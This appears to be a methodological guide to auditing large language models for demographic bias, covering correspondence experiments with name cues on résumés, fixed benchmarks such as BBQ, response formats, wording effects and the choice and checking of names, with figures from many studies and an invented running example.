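# Auditing Bias in Large Language Models at Scale: Methods and Reporting Standards

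## What a bias audit of a language model measures

A bias audit of a large language model is a documented test of whether the model's outputs differ between groups of people when the relevant facts are the same. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces new text in reply to what a user writes; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Employers use AI software to sort job applications, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

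Bias here means an unjustified difference between groups. An auditor can measure a difference, but deciding whether it is unjustified requires judging which facts ought to matter. For example, a medical model should consider a patient's pregnancy when it recommends a drug, but a hiring model should not treat two identical employment records differently because of the names on them.

Published definitions of bias vary. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) describes it as the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives or outcomes. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which the unequal treatment must "arise from historical and structural power asymmetries". A model that favours Black applicants over equally qualified White ones is biased under the UK definition but hard to classify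 under the survey's. Gao and colleagues, who found several such models, count a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. This convention is more useful for an audit because the auditor can report the size and direction of a gap and leave readers to debate its history.

Gallegos and colleagues write the requirement of equal treatment between groups G and G′ as |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε. Applying it requires choosing both M, an outcome measure such as the share of applicants shortlisted, and ε, the largest difference that the auditor will tolerate.

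### Four kinds of bias

Researchers call it allocational harm when unequal decisions give one group fewer jobs, loans or treatments than another. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo advanced applicants with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with Black-associated names.

Stereotyped content harms a group by how it portrays that group. *AI Insights* gives the example of a model that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women. Even if such a model never denies anyone a job, it repeats the assumption to everyone who uses it.

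A system can also work less well for some people than for others. Gallegos and colleagues cite software that misclassified African-American English phrases as not English more often than their Standard American English equivalents. To detect unequal quality of service, an auditor scores accuracy or helpfulness separately for each group of users.

In an audit for political slant, the groups being compared are viewpoints. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described the problem in 2025 as a model arguing more persuasively for one side or refusing to engage with some arguments. For example, a model might write a compelling essay for one party's tax policy and a weak one for the other party's. Finding no bias of one kind provides little evidence about other kinds, so an auditor has to name the kind being tested.

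### The correspondence experiment

The standard method for detecting unequal decisions is older than language models. Economists had long known that Black workers in the United States earned less and were more often unemployed than White workers. But employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so any gap in hiring might reflect something the researchers had missed. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by using fictitious applicants.

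The researchers adapted real résumés from job-search websites and sorted them into higher and lower quality. For most of the newspaper advertisements they answered in Boston and Chicago, they picked two résumés of each quality. They then randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé in each quality pair and a distinctively White name to the other. They sent 4,870 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 advertisements and recorded which résumés led an employer to call or e-mail about an interview.

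Employers responded to 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. At those rates, a White applicant needed to send about 10 applications to get one callback, and a Black applicant about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, the rest of the résumé could not account for the gap of 3.20 percentage points.

This design is a correspondence experiment, which submits otherwise identical applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. That signal, here a name, is called the cue. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged three limits of their version, all of which also apply to audits of language models: a callback is not a job offer or a wage, some employers may not have noticed the names, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group.

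An auditor of a language model can also put two names on the same résumé and compare the answers directly, which the economists could not do. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, but a model that receives each application in a fresh conversation has no record of the earlier one.

A simpler audit runs real applications through the model and compares selection rates. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, using 801 applications for teaching posts in Texas that GPT-3.5 rated from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants had the higher rate, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown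 whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications. So the researchers ran a correspondence experiment, making eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The 2023 and 2024 models they tested generally rated the female and minority versions moderately higher.

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, identical within each pair except for the name, and asked for a yes or no on a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. The flip rate is how often the answer changes when only the cue changes. The White-named applicant got the yes in 953 of those pairs, and the Black-named applicant did in 443. The contrast is the estimated difference in outcome between one group and a reference group, which here is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or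 2.12 percentage points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the contrast, so a model can change its answer often and still have a contrast near zero.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from changes in how companies train models after the initial training on text. That is plausible, though their data include only one model from 2023.

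### Fixed question sets

For several years the usual alternative was a fixed list of test questions with known answers. The best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It contains 58,492 examples, built from hand-written templates about nine kinds of social bias. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to answer who was forgetful. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. In a longer version, the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old.

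Each template also has a reversed question (who was not forgetful?), which helps distinguish stereotyping from a general tendency to name one group. Models at the time often relied on stereotypes when the text did not contain the answer. When it did, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if the correct answer matched the stereotype than if it contradicted it.

BBQ is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scores 100% on questions that don't provide enough information to answer, and that the three other Claude models in the comparison score at least 98.6%, so these questions barely distinguish the models. The model scores 89.9% on the versions that do provide enough information. Its errors there lean slightly away from stereotypes, because it is marginally more likely to answer "cannot be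 determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype.

Fixed question sets are still easy to score, and *AI Insights* still lists BBQ among the required checks for medium-risk applications. But a model can decline to guess about strangers in every test question and still shortlist job applicants unequally. A correspondence experiment measures bias by comparing answers, because no single answer is right or wrong.

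### Putting the question to a model

Some terms recur in every audit. A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to the model. It often follows a system prompt, which gives standing instructions. An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send prompts and collect answers, and each exchange is a call. The provider is the company that serves the model, and the model identifier is the name or dated version string used to request a particular model. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token; at zero, the model always takes the most probable one. In reasoning mode, a model generates intermediate working before its final answer.

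Gao and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word. They then supplied a job posting and a candidate profile through the APIs of three hosting services. They set the temperature to zero and turned off reasoning for the GPT-5 models. Choices like these make up the configuration, which is everything besides the model that shapes its answer. A finding about GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off may not hold with reasoning on.

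### Who audits, and what they audit

Providers that audit their own models can study real user requests that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examined how the chatbot's answers changed with the user's name across millions of real requests. The researchers used another language model to analyse the transcripts so that staff did not have to read them. Answer quality did not differ with the gender, race or ethnicity that a name suggested. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains on older models. The study measured what OpenAI calls first-person fairness, which is fairness to the user rather than to a third person about whom an institution is making a decision, such as a job applicant.

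No outsider could have run that study without the company's help, but the company also chose the measure and published the result. The same caution applies when a provider grades its competitors. Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) that Anthropic's test of political even-handedness gave two Claude models 95%, against 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic's own models did not score highest, but the test relies on Anthropic's definition of even-handedness.

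Outsiders such as Gao and colleagues choose their own questions, but they usually test the model through an API, not in the product that people use. A product adds a system prompt, filters, perhaps a memory of earlier chats, and often a human who reads the output. These additions can make a large difference. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which measure safety rather than bias, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time on the API without a system prompt and 94% of the time on claude.ai, the consumer product. Anthropic also tests political even-handedness in both set-ups.

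Independent studies of deployed hiring systems are rare because vendors hold the data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. They found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the outcomes met the US legal standard for adverse impact on Black applicants. The records cover real applicants' outcomes, which tests with invented résumés cannot measure. But interpreting them raises the same difficulty that Gaebler and colleagues met in Texas, because differences in selection rates alone cannot separate bias from differences between the applicants.

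### What scale adds

Making more calls to a model reduces random error, but it does not show whether a result holds for another model, job or language. An audit "at scale" therefore also has to cover more models, jobs and languages.

Auditing several models matters because their results can differ, as those of the 14 models in the hiring study did. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, the peer-reviewed version of OpenAI's study, covers six models. Including more groups matters because a model that treats Black and White men alike may not treat Black and White women alike. The choice of tasks matters too: of the 66 tasks OpenAI examined, "Write a story" most often produced a stereotype. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) audits six model families in medicine rather than hiring. Within a single task, the form of the answer can matter as much as the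 group, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) when they compared ratings with rankings.

Stereotypes differ between languages, and a question set written for American English will miss many of them. *BharatBBQ* (2025) rebuilds BBQ for several languages in an Indian setting. Audit results can also change over time because providers replace and alter their models. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and was not detectable in 2026.

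Breadth also lets an auditor examine each part separately. In the vendor data, Bommasani and colleagues could see the adverse impact only when they examined each position separately, because it averaged out when they pooled the positions.

### A running example

The example from here on is an invented audit with illustrative numbers. An auditor wants to know whether five language models treat Black and White job applicants differently when screening résumés. The auditor prepares 250 résumés and 80 names, 40 Black-associated and 40 White-associated, and puts every name on every résumé. Each model is asked whether to shortlist the applicant and must answer yes or no. This required form of answer is called the response format.

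If the auditor draws one answer per application, each model receives 80 × 250 = 20,000 calls, half with Black-associated names and half with White-associated names. Five models receive 100,000 calls in total. With White-associated names as the reference group, a model's contrast is the share of yes answers among its 10,000 calls with Black-associated names minus the share among its 10,000 calls with White-associated names. A contrast of one percentage point corresponds to a difference of 100 shortlistings between the two groups. Even with this many calls, the audit covers only two groups, one task, one kind of cue and one response format.

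## Choosing the question and the response format

Whether an audit finds a model biased depends on which applicants, which decision and which form of answer the auditor chooses. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The work histories were identical, but the names, pronouns and a few descriptive words differed. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. The models' lists of suitable jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. Their written recommendations described the women as warmer and less assertive, largely because the researchers had put such words into the résumés. An auditor who asked only for job lists would have judged the same models less biased than one who asked only for salaries.

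### From a question to a testable claim

To make the question testable, an auditor has to settle seven things before collecting data. The table lists them for the running example, whose numbers are illustrative.

| What to settle | Running example |
|---|---|
| Population | Five models, each in one fixed configuration, screening 250 résumés under 80 names |
| Task | Deciding whether to shortlist an applicant |
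| Groups | Applicants with Black-associated names and applicants with White-associated names |
| Reference group | Applicants with White-associated names |
| Outcome | Share of yes answers among valid answers |
| Smallest difference that matters | One percentage point, in either direction |
| Primary test | For each model, whether the contrast differs from zero, with a correction for making five tests |

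For each model, the claim is then that, when it screens these résumés in this configuration, it shortlists applicants with Black-associated names at a different rate from applicants with White-associated names. This claim can be tested against data, unlike "the model is biased", which a defender can always maintain by pointing to some other task or group.

The auditor may draw conclusions only about the population the audit covers. If all 250 résumés are for office jobs, the audit provides little evidence about nursing or construction jobs.

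The auditor has to choose the smallest difference that matters by judging its consequences, because a statistical formula can't supply it. One way to choose is to compare with human employers. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers made contact by 2.1 percentage points. A threshold of one point is about half that. With this threshold, the audit can find a gap, show that any gap is smaller than one point, or be too imprecise to do either. Showing that a gap is small requires an equivalence test, because the lack of a significant difference may only mean that there were too few data.

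Auditors need to choose the primary test in advance because an audit allows so many comparisons. With several job types, response formats and wordings, an auditor could run dozens of tests, and a few would look significant by chance. Researchers in other fields deal with this by preregistering, or publishing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this safeguard is weak when the data come from a language model. Anyone can query a released model, so a researcher can try many analyses, keep the one that gives the desired result and only then register it. The paper's remedy is to register the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. Someone auditing a model already in use can't wait for that, but can disclose every earlier run and repeat the registered test on the provider's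 next model.

### Ratings and yes-or-no decisions

A rating can reveal small differences in how a model judges two applicants even when both would get an interview, but some of these differences may be too small to matter. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to score CVs from 1 to 10. CVs with female names scored higher on average. The gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant gap.

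Ratings affect applicants only when someone turns them into decisions, and the decision rule can matter as much as the scores. In the Texas teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied, which group had the higher selection rate depended on the cutoff. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models score résumés from 1 to 100 and shortlisted every résumé with the top score for its job. Under that rule, a single point can keep an applicant off the list. The researchers also gave each résumé a minor weakness, such as a missing secondary skill. Without one, many résumés might have scored 100, and a cue could have lowered those scores but not raised them.

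A yes-or-no answer is closer to what happens to an applicant, and the contrast is easy to explain as a difference in the share shortlisted. But this format hides any difference too small to change the answer. If a model shortlists 98% of applicants, changing the name will almost never change the outcome, so a contrast near zero is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. A small pilot can show whether the overall yes rate is far enough from 0% and 100%. The running example uses yes or no because shortlisting is the decision at issue.

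### Rankings and forced choices

Models can rate applicants almost equally when judging them separately and still prefer one group when comparing them. Rozado also showed the models pairs of CVs for the same job, one with a male name and one with a female name, and then swapped the names. The models picked the CV with the female name 56.9% of the time, although their separate ratings of the same CVs had barely differed by gender. This is likely because a forced choice between near-equals lets even a very slight preference decide the outcome. The result is relevant to an employer choosing between two similar finalists, but much less relevant to one separating strong applications from weak ones.

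Order had a larger effect than gender in that experiment. The models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Labels had a small effect too. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. Order also affects choices from long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models choosing among 160 options favored those near the front. The researchers then reversed the numbering, so that early options had high numbers, and concluded that the order itself was the main cause.

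Showing every pair in both orders keeps the order effect out of the average contrast, but it cannot recover a gender preference that the order effect hides. A model that always picks the first candidate will select men and women equally often across the two orders, even if it would otherwise have selected one gender more often. An employer who uses this model and lists the applicants only once will still favour whoever comes first.

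Auditors also have to decide whether to allow ties. Tan and colleagues allowed them, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the prompt forbids ties, a model must choose even when there is no good reason to prefer one option, and some models' responses then describe the choice as random. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) checked whether such choices were random in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* by swapping the order of the options. Random choices would favour the same group in both orders about half the time, but most of the models did so considerably more often.

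### Free text

Free-text answers can show differences that numeric or yes/no answers cannot, such as recommendations that praise one applicant's leadership and another's kindness. However, an auditor then has to label the answers, and labeling introduces its own errors.

Even simple word counts can mislead. The male résumés in the study by Keita and colleagues sometimes contained the word "strong", which the models could copy into their recommendations. If an auditor deletes from each recommendation only the words that appeared in that applicant's résumé, "strong" disappears from the men's recommendations but stays in the women's, which creates a gap even if the model is unbiased. The researchers instead deleted the same words from both recommendations in each pair. To check the method, they copied every male recommendation into the matching female record and confirmed that the measured gap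 was exactly zero.

Asking a model for a decision and an explanation together measures two different things. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) required eight models to choose an answer to a question about a stereotype and explain the choice. The choice and the explanation disagreed in 34.2% of 7,959 responses, usually because the choice matched the stereotype while the explanation did not endorse it. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Only 61.2% of choices were the same with and without the required two-part form. Auditors who want explanations should therefore collect them in separate calls, unless the deployed system also asks for both at once.

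### Does the format reverse the bias?

Earlier audits had produced conflicting results about the direction of bias, even for the same model. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the response format caused the conflict. He wrote 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, varied the names, and gave them to 14 models. Each model rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several together, and divided $10,000 among them.

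When rating, the models favoured Black claimants over White ones by 0.09 points, and Hispanic and Asian claimants by smaller margins. When ranking, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White ones. They placed Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions behind, though that estimate was compatible with no difference, and Black claimants faced no detectable penalty. The effect clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and it was small in both formats.

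Making the test less obvious had a larger effect when the models divided money. When the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names, nearly all the models split the $10,000 equally. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving the claimants different stories, rotating the names so that each group appeared with each story equally often. Equal splits became rare for race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The stories themselves had a much larger effect, as claimants whose need had outside causes received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it.

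In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they paired each of 12 applications with 40 names. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applicants with ties allowed. Some rankings compared identical applications, while others used Lukk's method of disguise.

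The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in each field and format. None of these 36 planned contrasts remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The primary test, fixed before data collection, was whether the Black–White contrast in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. This interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the primary test alone cannot rule one out.

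The results for each format are more informative:

- **Rating:** Black applicants in hiring scored 0.047 points higher than White ones (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's figure. Lending showed almost the same advantage and triage showed almost none. A small, real advantage in ratings remains plausible.
- **Yes or no:** The models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. This is the format closest to the running example, and the interval leaves little room for a gap of one point.
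- **Ranking:** The first estimate for hiring was too imprecise to exclude Lukk's penalty, so the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked positions and disclosed that they had done so after seeing the first result. The combined contrast was 0.008 positions in favour of Black applicants.

The researchers set the margins for their equivalence tests at Lukk's published effects. In hiring, the combined ranking data excluded a penalty larger than 0.052 positions, which is within the margin of 0.067. In lending and triage, the smallest effects that the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of the published size could go undetected. The hiring result is for Black applicants, however, whereas Lukk's 0.067 was for Asian claimants, and the hiring estimates for Asian applicants were much less precise.

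A finding of no difference means little unless the audit could have detected a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. At 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close to the planted values, but their intervals included zero. The method therefore works for moderate disparities but hasn't been shown to detect effects as small as the ones in dispute. In the running example, the auditor could change 100 of a model's yes answers for Black-associated names to no, which lowers the contrast by one point, and see whether the full analysis detects a gap of that size.

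Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original requests on their five models. Both of his effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was clearly different from zero. The reversal may be due to something about charitable requests, or to Lukk's models having to put claimants in order, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Their results are evidence against a general reversal, but only for the kind of ranking they used.

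### Why ties on identical applications reveal nothing

Lukk suggested that equal splitting might be a response to an obvious test of racial or gender bias. His evidence was that the models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed in the cause of need. But the cause of need is a reason to treat people differently, so this comparison can't show whether race and gender in particular prompted the equal splits.

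As a better control, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of an application that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models judged all of these to be tied, just as they did all the copies that differed only in race. They judged none to be tied when the applications differed in quality.

Such ties are uninformative because a fair model and a biased one could both produce them. When a model sees four identical applications side by side and may rank them equally, a tie is the obvious answer, however it would treat applicants who differed. Models also often recognise such transparent comparisons as tests. The identical applications in this study were always easy to recognise as a test, so the data cannot show whether the format or this recognition caused the ties. Forbidding ties would not help, because apart from the name, only position would give the model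 a systematic way to choose between identical texts. A better design would have the model rank applications of varying quality, with the same mix of strong and weak ones in each group.

This problem does not affect the running example because each call contains only one application. The same answer under two names is therefore evidence of equal treatment.

Listing order also affected the disguised rankings. First-listed applicants gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic contrast. The difference between these two estimates was uncertain, so the data support the claim that order mattered about as much as the largest demographic contrast, but not that it mattered more.

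### Wording, framing and answer options

Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign that rewording the question changed the racial contrast in hiring, but several other studies have found that measured bias depends heavily on how the auditor asks.

Gan and colleagues asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotype statements, using five questions with the same meaning. For 17.1% of the combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once. Some of this was ordinary instability, since 6.3% of answers changed when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times, compared with an average of 10.5% when they used three wordings. The 6.3% is the instability floor, so only the excess of about four percentage points is evidence of a wording effect. Changing the task had a larger effect. When the researchers presented the same statements in four kinds of test, 9 of the 28 pairs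 of models swapped places at least once in the ranking from least to most biased.

*Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the answer options the same while changing the scene around them. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotyped choices by up to 9 percentage points. Describing the observer as unlike the people in question raised it by 13 points in one model. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that auditors should ask "under what conditions does bias appear". That is good advice, but their question was about what "most people would consider typical", so a more stereotyped answer for 1990 may be an accurate description of 1990. The same applies to their exploratory hiring test, where the question was whom most hiring managers of the time would have preferred.

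Marcuzzi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that answer options affect measured bias. They compared separate yes-or-no questions (should the school hire Mary?) with forced choices (Mary or James?), using a score from 0 for equal treatment to 1 for always favouring the same side. On a set of gender stereotypes, ten models scored between 0.51 and 0.65 under forced choice, which was 0.12 to 0.34 higher than with separate questions. On questions about who should receive a benefit, the models mostly favoured women, but the scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.77. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score, which fell to 0.24 without the instruction to reason step by step and to 0.33 when the model could decline to answer. But this option does not reliably lower the score, since adding it raised a Llama 4 model's score from 0.22 to 0.35.

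These findings conflict less with the null result on wording than they appear to, because they mostly concern a different quantity. Gan and colleagues measured how often a model's answers changed, while Vohra and Ravikiran measured whether the difference between two groups changed. If a new wording raises the ratings for both groups by the same amount, the answers change but the difference between the groups stays the same.

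The prompts also contained different amounts of information. A stereotype statement gives a model only the stereotype, while a résumé provides experience and skills. When Marcuzzi and colleagues supplied enough information to determine the right answer, the difference between separate questions and forced choices was no longer significant. These studies also made larger changes to the prompt. Moving a scene to 1990 or removing the option to decline changes the question itself, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran only paraphrased an instruction.

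Their null result is also limited. It covers two paraphrases in one field, and the intervals for the change in the rating contrast extend about 0.07 points either way. That rules out large effects of paraphrasing on these ratings. But the bias under study, the original contrast, was 0.047 points, so a paraphrase that eliminated it would still fit the data.

The same test shows how a design flaw can look like bias. At first, one paraphrase seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. But the schedule had placed Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the change due to wording shrank to 0.01 points.

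It is better to use several wordings and keep them balanced across groups. This doesn't have to require more responses. Gan and colleagues used 200 responses per model to estimate each model's average score across 360 prompts. Using a single prompt gave an average error of 10.63 percentage points, while spreading the same number of responses at random across prompts and statements reduced it to 1.86.

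In the running example, the auditor could write five versions of the shortlisting question and assign each to 50 résumés. Each résumé would keep the same version for all 80 names, so an effect of wording could not be mistaken for an effect of race. Each model would still receive 20,000 calls.

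## Building the test data

Each prompt in a correspondence experiment combines a cue to group membership with material, such as a résumé, that should be the same for every group. A flaw in either can look like bias. If the cue also signals social class, the auditor may mistake a reaction to class for a reaction to race. If the material differs between groups, that difference may explain any gap in the model's responses.

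### Four kinds of cue

Auditors mostly signal a person's group with a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. Most studies have used only one of these cues and treated the result as a finding about the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of cue changes the result. The study started with 501 requests for advice on health, salary and law, in which the right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender, and expanded them into 14,440 questions. Adding the cues produced 14.8 million prompts for Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

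For names, the researchers put a short note before the question giving the user's first name. For explicit statements, a similar note gave the user's race, gender or both. For dialect, a small OpenAI model rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. For conversation history, they put an earlier chat between a chatbot and a Black or White American before the question.

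For each question, the researchers then measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, and correlated these shifts between cues. A correlation near 1 means that two cues shifted the answers to the same questions in the same way. Three lists of Black-associated names correlated at about 0.99 with one another, though they shared few names. Names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84. Conversation histories correlated with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect at only about 0.49.

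The 0.99 correlation between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks that any good list of names will do, because the shifts under Black-associated and White-associated names also correlated at about 0.99. The models were probably reacting mostly to the presence of a name, whichever group it suggested, so the three lists would have agreed even if they signalled race very differently.

The direction of bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three topics and three models, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results in the comparison between Black and White users. When Tonneau and colleagues took the most common conclusion in each combination as the reference, a single cue led to a different conclusion in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, including cases where only one of the two conclusions was that a gap existed. The gaps were modest, with the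 ratio of Black to White outcomes always between 0.92 and 1.08.

The disagreement arises partly because the cues differ in how clearly they signal race and in what else they change. The table gives the figures from Tonneau and colleagues. Prompts without a cue averaged 42 words.

| Cue | What else changes | Average words per prompt | How often GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" from a Black-associated cue |
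|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Class, familiarity | 48 | 9% to 36%, depending on the list |
| Dialect | Grammar, formality | 42 | 10% |
| Conversation history | Topic, tone, length | 182 to 288 | Under 1% |
| Explicit statement | Little | 49 | 99% |

A model can react to a cue without identifying the group it signals. OLMo2 never guessed that a user writing in AAVE was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. The change may partly be a reaction to non-standard English in general, because AAVE was compared with standard English rather than with a non-standard dialect that White Americans speak.

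*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 10.5 million responses by seven models. Average answers were similar across six cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue. Explicit statements of race or gender produced the strongest bias, but users seldom make such statements to a chatbot, so an audit that relies on them may overstate the bias users encounter.

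For some groups, however, there is no good alternative to stating the user's group outright, because a name doesn't indicate whether a person uses a wheelchair or lives in a small town. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) therefore did this when testing advice on pay and prices in India for 87 identities.

The most useful cue is usually one that will appear in the deployed system's input, such as a name for a résumé screener. Conversation history and dialect are more realistic cues for a chatbot. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues and reporting each separately, because an average could hide opposite effects.

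### What a name signals

Names associated with different races also tend to suggest different social classes. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) uses the first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and groups them by how educated the mothers of children with those names were. Of the 18 White-associated names, 11 were in the highest education group and none were in the lowest. Of the 14 Black-associated names, none were in the highest group and two were in the lowest. A model that favoured the White-associated names might be responding to class, race or both.

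Names can also suggest that someone is foreign. In one list that Tonneau and colleagues used, the Black-associated names include Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in West Africa, and the White-associated names include Patryk, Binyomin and Niamh, which suggest Polish, Orthodox Jewish and Irish families. Choosing the names most strongly associated with a race predictably leads to this, because such names are often rare and confined to one community. Another list they used contains "Micahel", apparently a misspelling of Michael, so an auditor who puts that name on a résumé is also testing how the model reacts to typing errors.

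Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, ran a perception check on the names in their tests of hiring, lending and medical triage. The check recovered the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived social class varied with race. They conclude that any gap they find is a response to everything a name signals, including class.

How much the class associations of names matter depends on the claim. An auditor testing whether applicants with these names are less likely to get an interview doesn't need to remove the effect of class, because it is part of how those applicants are treated. To test whether race alone caused the gap, the auditor should at least choose Black-associated and White-associated names with similar class associations. This isolates race better, but it makes the names less typical of their groups, and some difference in class or familiarity will probably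 remain.

A model might link a surname with elite universities and still treat applicants with that surname like everyone else. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) therefore takes such a link only as evidence of a status association. To show bias in hiring, the auditor still has to test hiring decisions.

### Choosing and checking names

An audit needs several names per group because one name cannot represent a group. If a model rejects Lakisha more often than Emily, the reason could be specific to either name rather than to the group. Using too few names also makes the results look more certain than they are.

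*Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, from a list based on voter registrations and mortgage data. Weeber and colleagues chose five names per group from North Carolina's voter register. They considered a name only if 90% of the people with that name in the register belonged to the group. In the running example, each list of 40 names should contain 20 women's and 20 men's names, so that an effect of gender is not mistaken for an effect of race.

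Asking a language model to write the lists is quicker but less accurate. *ℓBISG* (2026) compares surname lists written by a model with lists based on US Census data. Among registered voters in Florida, 26.9% had a surname that appeared on the model's lists for more than one racial group, compared with 0.04% for the Census lists. The Census lists were also more precise for every group. The comparison covers only surnames, but a model could make similar mistakes with first names.

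Surnames can also signal race. *Bias in the Tails* strengthens the signal by pairing first names with common surnames that are strongly associated with the same race. *Following the Preference* draws surnames from one list of ten, independently of the first name, so that an untested surname does not add to the signal. The shared list is safer for the running example, provided the first names signal race clearly enough on their own.

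Records show which people have a given name, but not what other people or a model will infer from it. Published research on perceptions is of limited help because, as *Following the Preference* notes, the main studies of perceived race and class give their results for individual names only as charts. An auditor can ask a small panel to guess the race, class and birthplace of people with each name, and replace any names that are unclear or stand out on class.

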